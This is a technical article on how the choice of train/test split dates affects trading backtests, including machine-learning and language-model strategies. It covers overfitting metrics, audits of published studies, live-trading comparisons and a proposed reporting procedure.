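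In the original notation, a winner ranked $r$th from the worst among $M$ strategies has relative rank $\omega=r/(M+1)$ and logit $\lambda=\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$. The logit is negative when the winner is below the median, and the probability of backtest overfitting is the share of divisions with $\lambda\le0$.

Here is an example with four strategies and four blocks, all equally volatile, so that the Sharpe ratio over two blocks is roughly the average of the two ratios:

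| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | All blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| C | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.00 |

Four blocks can be divided into halves in six ways:

| Selection blocks | Winner | Sharpe ratio in selection | Sharpe ratio in testing | Rank in testing |
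|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 1.75 | −0.75 | 4th |
| 1 and 3 | B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 2nd |
| 1 and 4 | A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3rd |
| 2 and 3 | C | 0.65 | 0.10 | 3rd |
| 2 and 4 | A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2nd |
| 3 and 4 | C | 1.50 | −0.75 | 4th |

The winner ranked third or fourth in four of the six divisions, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 67%. A would have ranked first in an ordinary backtest over all four blocks, but it made all of its money in the first two.

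If selection were pure luck, the winner would be as likely to finish above the median as below it, and the probability would be around one half. A value above one half means the past winner usually did worse than most of the other candidates, so choosing a strategy at random would probably have been better. This can happen when strategies profit in different regimes, as A and C do. It can also happen when all candidates have nearly the same average return over the full period, because one that does unusually well in half of the blocks must then do unusually badly in the rest.

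The number describes the selection procedure, not the chance that a particular strategy is worthless. Ten equally good versions of a profitable strategy could give a value near one half, because the choice between them doesn't matter. Candidates that all lose money could give a value near zero, as long as the same one always loses the least. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (Sun and Lyuu, 2022) points out that the method also can't judge a strategy that was the only candidate.

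For machine-learning models, the returns in step 1 should come from data the models did not train on. The procedure never refits the models, so if they trained on the whole period, their returns in both halves would contain memorised noise, which alone could keep the winner ahead. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* meets this requirement by calculating the probability alongside its walk-forward tests.

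The selection and testing halves correspond to the validation and test windows of a single split, so the procedure gives a rough idea of how often a different validation period would have led the developer to pick a model that then performed poorly in testing.

### The dispute over training on the future

Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024) made the strongest claim for the combinatorial method in *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era*. They compared it with walk-forward testing and with K-fold cross-validation, which holds out each block once, with and without purging. They used simulated prices that combined standard models of randomly varying volatility, sudden jumps, short bursts of strong trend, and regime switches. The combinatorial method did best on both the probability of backtest overfitting and the deflated Sharpe ratio. Walk-forward testing was notably weak at preventing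 false discoveries, and its results were less stable over time.

The two K-fold versions performed about equally well. This is consistent with Everesteer's results, because purging matters much less for long blocks than for single random days. With five-day targets, only four training days on either side of a two-year block have targets that overlap with the block's, while a random validation day usually has training days right beside it.

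Walk-forward results are probably less stable in real markets too, because a walk-forward test has fewer test days and its early models may have little training data. It is less clear that the combinatorial method would predict live performance better. In a simulator that switches between a fixed set of regimes, data from later years help predict earlier ones, and critics of the method doubt that real markets work this way. The probability of backtest overfitting also ignores the order of the blocks, so it is not enough to show that the combinatorial method would predict live performance better.

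Critics mainly object that the combinatorial method can train a model on information that no trader had at the time. Suppose a signal predicts rising prices when interest rates are low and falling prices when they are high. A model that takes the interest rate as an input can learn both relations only if its training data include years with low rates and years with high rates. In the six-block example, suppose rates are low in the first four blocks and high in the last two, 2022–2023 and 2024–2025. The model's Sharpe ratio in a block is 0.8 if it has learned the relation that holds there and −0.8 if it has not.

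A trader who retrained before every block would have started 2022 with a model that had not been trained on high rates, and would have had a Sharpe ratio of −0.8 in 2022–2023. The combinatorial method tests that block with five models. The four whose training data include 2024–2025 have a ratio of 0.8, and the one that also held out 2024–2025 has −0.8, so the average for the block is 0.48. Four of the five complete paths have a ratio of 0.8 and the fifth has 0.27. Mixing regimes in the training data almost hides the loss that a live strategy would have suffered when conditions changed.

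A developer at the start of 2026 would have both kinds of year in the training data. If the next two years resemble any of the past twelve, the combinatorial average may forecast the next model's performance better than the walk-forward result. If they are unlike any of those years, the walk-forward result for 2022–2023 is the better warning. Reporting both takes 15 training runs for the combinatorial test and five for a walk-forward test that starts with one block of training data.

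Relying on a single recent period can also mislead, as another part of Everesteer's tests shows. The agents could also check their models on a practice year that came after the training data. In the runs that produced valid forecasts, 96% of the models had a negative score in that year, yet 98% had a positive score in all four of the following years. In a separate experiment with virtual money, eight agents reversed their forecasts because of the practice year and bet on the reversed forecasts. They lost 24 of these 25 bets, while agents lost 16 of the 714 other bets.

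At a hackathon on the same platform, one agent investigated why the practice year was misleading. Across inputs, the ability to predict returns in the first test year had a correlation of 0.46 with the same ability in the 25-year training history, and zero correlation with it in the practice year. The long history, which included different market regimes, was the better guide in this case. However, every run faced the same sequence of five years, so all the runs together provide only one example of a misleading year. In another market, the most recent year could be the first sign of a lasting change.

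Random and chronological tests can also serve different purposes for the same model. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (Amico, Jelinčič et al., 2026) describes a market simulator trained to learn the joint day-to-day movements of several financial series. Testing such a model on randomly held-out windows would show whether it had learned how the market behaved over the whole period, and a chronological split would show whether what it had learned still held later.

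### Simulated price histories

These methods all reuse one price history. A simulator can generate thousands of others, including some with crashes at different dates or long bear markets that never happened. The simplest approach is to choose a formula for how prices move and estimate its parameters from past data. Carr and López de Prado did this with a formula in which prices tend to return to an average level, then tested trading rules on the simulated prices.

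Sun and Lyuu simulated 800 days of a random walk, on which no trading rule can have an expected profit, and searched for the best settings of a simple rule that buys or shorts on a fixed day each month. The best settings had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.62 over the 400 days used for the search and about −1.02 over the next 400. Testing the settings on many simulated paths instead of one would average out this kind of luck.

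Since nobody knows the true process behind real prices, Sun and Lyuu proposed learning it with a generative adversarial network, which pairs a neural network that generates artificial price paths with one that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They tested the idea on simulated processes so that they could compare the generated paths with paths from the true process. They combined each of two processes with each of two trading rules and tried 100 settings per combination. Generated and true paths led to the same conclusion for between 73 and 100 of those settings. That is useful for screening out bad strategies, but the experiment did not involve real prices, and the network learned only some properties of a standard model of stock prices. A real market would be harder to learn because it has only one history to train on.

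A block bootstrap reuses runs of real days, so it needs no model of prices, but it breaks up any pattern longer than a run. If the runs average 21 days, a signal based on the past year's return would combine about twelve unrelated periods. A strategy that follows long trends would then look worthless on the resampled data even if it worked on the real data.

Simulated histories can also help explain a gap between two split dates. Suppose a strategy's Sharpe ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the split moves by a year. The developer could simulate 500 histories without a regime change, train and test the model at both split dates in each, and count how often the ratio changes by at least 0.8. This would take 1,000 training runs, but it would include the effects of retraining and model selection, which the simple formula for overlapping windows leaves out. If a gap this large appears in 30% of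 the histories, the real one needs no special explanation. If it appears in 1%, the market may have changed, or the simulated prices may not be volatile enough.

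## How published trading studies choose and report their test periods

Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers from a curated collection, 75 of which tested a trading strategy built on a language model. The median test window was 12 months among the 69 papers that stated one, and 18 papers tested on six months or less. Over a one-year window, a strategy needs a Sharpe ratio of about 1.64 to be significantly above zero at the one-sided 5% level.

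| Practice | Papers out of 75 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the strategy with buy-and-hold or an index | 47 | 63% |
| Deducts trading costs | 37 | 49% |
| Controls for overlap between the test and the language model's training data | 21 | 28% |
| Reports the number of trials, without adjusting for it | 23 | 31% |
| Reports a result adjusted for multiple trials | 7 | 9% |

Zhang chose the papers, the coding rules and five hypotheses before coding began. The results supported two of the hypotheses, that test windows are short and that few papers rule out that the language model had trained on data from the test period. A third, that fewer than 10% of papers would report a trial count or an adjusted result, failed because 40% did. But 13 of the 23 unadjusted trial counts covered only repeated runs with different seeds. The share was 23% when counting only papers that disclosed or adjusted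 for their search over strategies or settings.

The other two hypotheses were that shorter tests and tests without trading costs would have higher Sharpe ratios. Zhang took Sharpe ratios only from abstracts and conclusions, which left 13 papers, with a median ratio of 2.0. The rank correlation between test length and Sharpe ratio was −0.10. With so few papers, only a correlation of about −0.48 or lower would have been significant, so the audit provides little evidence about whether shorter tests have higher Sharpe ratios.

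Language models coded the papers and had to support each entry with a quotation, which a program then searched for in the paper. A second, blind coding of 18 papers agreed with the first in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the item, though both codings could contain the same mistakes. Zhang sells research tools in this field and so has a commercial interest in showing that current practice is poor, but has published the codes and quotations for others to check.

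Xu and colleagues examined 18 papers chosen to cover different designs, so their counts do not estimate how common a practice is. In eight of the ten papers that used real market prices and gave complete dates, the longest continuous test was shorter than 365 days. Of the 14 papers that could have reported separate results for at least two defined market periods, probably only four did. Xu and colleagues name those four in their text but count six in their table, adding FinCon and TiMi. According to their text, FinCon defines only one period, and TiMi's cases differ by the assets traded rather than by period.

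The test period can also influence which assets a study includes. FinCon considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods combined, a count nobody could have known at the split date. CryptoTrade justified its choice of cryptocurrencies with market values from June 2024, although its main test periods were in 2023. Xu and colleagues point out that neither case shows how much the choice of assets changed the returns.

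*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested a language model's trades against market outcomes. Only 50 reported a chronological split, and 47 reported trading costs. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites another review, of 164 papers on language models in finance, which found that no single bias was discussed in more than 28% of them.

### What happened after the backtest

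*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the performance of 888 trading algorithms before and after their developers deployed them. The backtests ran from 2010 to the first half of 2015, and the later test ran from June 2015 to February 2016. LeCompte reports in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* that individual backtest measures such as the Sharpe ratio explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in later performance.

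This does not prove that the backtests were overfitted, because nine months is a very short test. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3 and their returns were independent, even a five-year backtest with no overfitting would explain only about 2% of the variation in the nine-month ratio. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would explain about 9%. The gap between backtested and later performance was larger for developers who had run more backtests, which is better evidence of overfitting.

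Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, studied 1,726 strategies that ten banks and asset managers launched for sale to institutional investors. Most follow fixed rules and many have no machine learning, but their launch dates work like split dates because they separate a simulated record from the live one that follows. The average Sharpe ratio fell from about 0.41 in the year before launch to 0.10 in the year after. The live figures exclude trading costs, and the sample omits strategies that were never launched. Liu works for an asset manager, which supplied the data.

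Strategies with a Sharpe ratio 1.0 higher before launch had a live ratio only about 0.14 higher on average. Noise alone could explain this small difference. A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1.0, so if the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.4, unbiased backtests would show the same difference. The fall in the average ratio after launch is harder to attribute to noise, unless institutions tend to launch strategies after good years.

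In Liu's results, a strategy's return at 10% volatility rose by about 0.8 percentage points in the year after launch if its category had done unusually badly beforehand, and fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points if the category had done unusually well. Some of this pattern is automatic, since a good year raises the starting figure. But the results still suggest that launching after a strong run, like choosing a convenient split date, can make a strategy look better than it is.

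Liu suggests deducting about 5 percentage points from the expected return for each standard deviation by which the category had beaten its long-run average. That seems too much. If category returns are roughly normal, the best and worst fifths of launch conditions are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so the four-to-five-point difference between them implies a deduction of less than 2 points per standard deviation.

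Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, separated the effect of the test period from that of simulated trading. They trained 32 methods on cryptocurrency data from 2021 to 2023, chose settings on 2024, and tested on 2025. They then ran 14 of the methods with simulated money on a live exchange from 4 June to 21 September 2026, and backtested them on the same days. These are the Sharpe ratios for five methods and for holding Bitcoin:

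| Method | Backtest, 2025 | Backtest, June–September 2026 | Simulated money, same days in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding Bitcoin | −0.18 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Convolutional network (TCN) | 1.62 | −3.42 | −3.24 |
| Graph network (GATs) | 1.57 | −1.24 | −0.56 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 1.08 | 2.90 | 2.59 |
| Reinforcement learning (MacroHFT) | 0.04 | 2.45 | 2.32 |
| Language-model agent (FinMem) | −0.78 | −0.51 | 0.74 |

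Across the study's 14 methods, changing the test period changed the backtested Sharpe ratio by 2.9 on average, with a median of 1.8. Replacing the backtest with trading simulated money on a live exchange over the same days changed the ratio by only 0.62.

Much of the change between periods could be chance. The difference between a one-year and a 110-day Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so chance alone would produce a median change of 1.4. Some methods' Sharpe ratios were also likely to fall because Yu and colleagues had picked those methods for their good results in 2025. But the Sharpe ratio of one network, TabNet, fell from 1.27 to −10.30, too large a drop for chance or selection to explain.

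Yu and colleagues traded four methods with real money for four weeks. Only one made a profit, and none matched Bitcoin's gain of 11.6%. Four weeks is too short to show whether a method has skill, because the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio over that period is about 3.5. A trial this short can still reveal execution problems. In this one, the average gap between the intended and actual price was about six times as large as with simulated money.

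*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* covers more agents, though most in its second group also traded simulated money. That group lost about $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July 2026. Over four days in August, 41% of its completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The sample came from a leaderboard, which may have favoured successful traders.

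### Fixing the rules and checking them by program

Two backtests with the same split date can give different Sharpe ratios if they calculate returns differently. Chan and Lee try to prevent this in QuantCortex with an "evaluation contract", a written set of rules for timing, cash, costs and accounting, together with programs that check them. A run stops if, for example, a cash return is missing or a portfolio's weights add up to more than one.

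The system records the time of each decision, the funds involved and their target weights, so Chan and Lee can recalculate the returns under different rules without changing the model's decisions. They did this for four strategies that chose among nine US sector funds from 2018 to 2025. One set of rules deliberately included a timing error, crediting each new portfolio with the return from the period that ended when the decision was made. Another removed trading costs.

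| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, correct rules | With the timing error | Without trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy funds that rose over the past year | 0.494 | 0.526 | 0.525 |
| Buy the three strongest funds | 0.596 | 0.572 | 0.630 |
| Buy recent losers | 0.439 | 0.055 | 0.531 |
| Boosted trees, average of five seeds | 0.529 | 0.409 | 0.606 |

The timing error reduced most of these Sharpe ratios, although it credited the strategies with returns from before they bought. The strategy that buys recent losers had the largest drop. If a fund falls from 100 to 90 and the strategy buys it at 90, the error includes the earlier 10% loss in the strategy's return. A timing error can therefore lower a backtest's Sharpe ratio, so a low ratio doesn't prove that the code is correct.

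One of Chan and Lee's checks is useful for any chronological split. They changed the prices after a cutoff date and confirmed that the model's decision on that date stayed the same. A different decision would have meant that the model was using information from the future.

A backtest can have valid accounting and still test a flawed strategy. Chan and Lee audited a weekly rotation strategy that compared each fund with a Nasdaq-100 fund, which was itself one of the candidates. That fund's score against itself should have been zero, but a rounding error made it slightly positive, and the strategy sometimes gave the fund a large weight. Correcting the error raised the Sharpe ratio from −0.044 to 0.032.

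The contract also does not prevent a researcher from choosing favourable dates. Chan and Lee wrote the rules for their sector study before downloading the data, but they did not register the rules externally, and they already knew what had happened in those markets. Nobody had recorded how many earlier versions of the rotation strategy its developers had tried, so Chan and Lee could not adjust its result for those attempts.

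### A procedure for reporting split dates

Zhang proposes that every paper report six things: the dated test window and number of assets, the language model and its training cutoff, the costs, the number of strategies or settings tried, a statistic adjusted for that number, and a comparison with a benchmark. These would fill most of the gaps in the audit, but they would not show what happens when the test period changes. A fuller procedure has six steps:

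| Step | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the dates and rules in advance | Changes made after a bad result | Less freedom to adapt the test |
| Plot the Sharpe ratio for every feasible split date | A result that holds only for a few dates | A training run for each date and seed |
| Report each fold and regime with an interval | Profit that comes from one episode | Wide intervals that are easy to overinterpret |
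| Add always-long and exposure-matched results for the same days | Market gains mistaken for skill | Very little, if daily positions are saved |
| Count the splits and settings tried | A good result found by searching | Complete records from the start |
| Keep a final period or run a live test | Overfitting to the development data | Less recent data for development, or a long wait |

The plan should fix the earliest and latest feasible splits, the main split for the headline result, the end of the test and the retraining schedule. If the data run from 2010 to 2025 and the developer wants at least eight years for training and at least two for testing, the feasible splits run from the end of 2017 to the end of 2023. The developer can use a public registry to prove when the plan was written. If an error turns up later, the developer can correct it and report the change, as Zhang did when a program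 selected the wrong papers for one hypothesis.

**Plot every split.** The range from 2017 to 2023 contains 73 month-end splits, so five seeds would require 365 training runs. Quarterly splits would reduce that to 125. Kolev and Karapandza recommend this kind of plot for return predictors. For a machine-learning strategy, it is more informative with two lines. One uses a model trained only on data up to the earliest split, so moving along it changes only the test period. The other retrains the model at every split. Here is a made-up example with constant volatility:

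| Split date | Model trained once, on data to 2017 | Model retrained at the split | Always long | 95% margin for each ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | ±0.69 |
| End of 2019 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.73 | ±0.80 |
| End of 2021 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | ±0.98 |
| End of 2023 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | ±1.39 |

Moving the split from the end of 2019 to the end of 2021 lowers the first model's Sharpe ratio from 0.37 to 0.10. Its trades are the same, so the fall comes entirely from dropping 2020 and 2021 from the test. With the split at the end of 2021, the retrained model's ratio is 0.40 higher because of newer training data and any change in the selected settings. If the two models' returns have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of that gap is about 0.32, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Always holding the asset beats both models at every split.

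Because the test windows overlap, a positive ratio at 70 of 73 dates is far weaker evidence than 70 successes in 73 separate tests.

The developer should show results for each fold and regime, defining regimes by a rule that doesn't depend on the strategy's results, such as whether market volatility was above its median. A strategy can have a losing fold without having failed. With a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, it has an 84% chance of at least one negative year in five independent years. The intervals help readers avoid treating such a year as evidence of a new regime.

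Always-long and exposure-matched benchmarks should cover the same days as the strategy and use the same costs and cash returns. Their results should appear on the split-date plot and beside the strategy's results for every fold. If the strategy's line on the plot rises and falls with the always-long line, the market probably explains much of the strategy's sensitivity to the split date.

Bailey and colleagues warned in 2014 that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tested, which prevents investors from judging the risk of overfitting. The number of trials depends on which results the developer could have selected. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a developer runs each of 12 configurations five times. Picking the configuration with the best average counts as 12 trials, while picking the best single run counts as 60. Plotting results for all the split dates does not add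 trials if the developer fixed the date for the headline result beforehand.

The developer can reserve the last two years of data for a final test, leave them out of the split-date plot, and use them only once. Many good strategies will fail this test. One with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 has only about a 41% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test in two years, so the developer should decide beforehand what to do if it fails. After the test, the model can be retrained on those two years before it trades.

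A live test can expose errors in the backtest long before it can establish a Sharpe ratio. The developer runs the backtest on the live days and subtracts its return from the live return each day, which removes most of the market's movement. If live returns are 0.02 percentage points a day lower on average and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the shortfall is two standard errors from zero after 100 trading days. That shortfall adds up to about 5% a year, which would eliminate the profit of many strategies.
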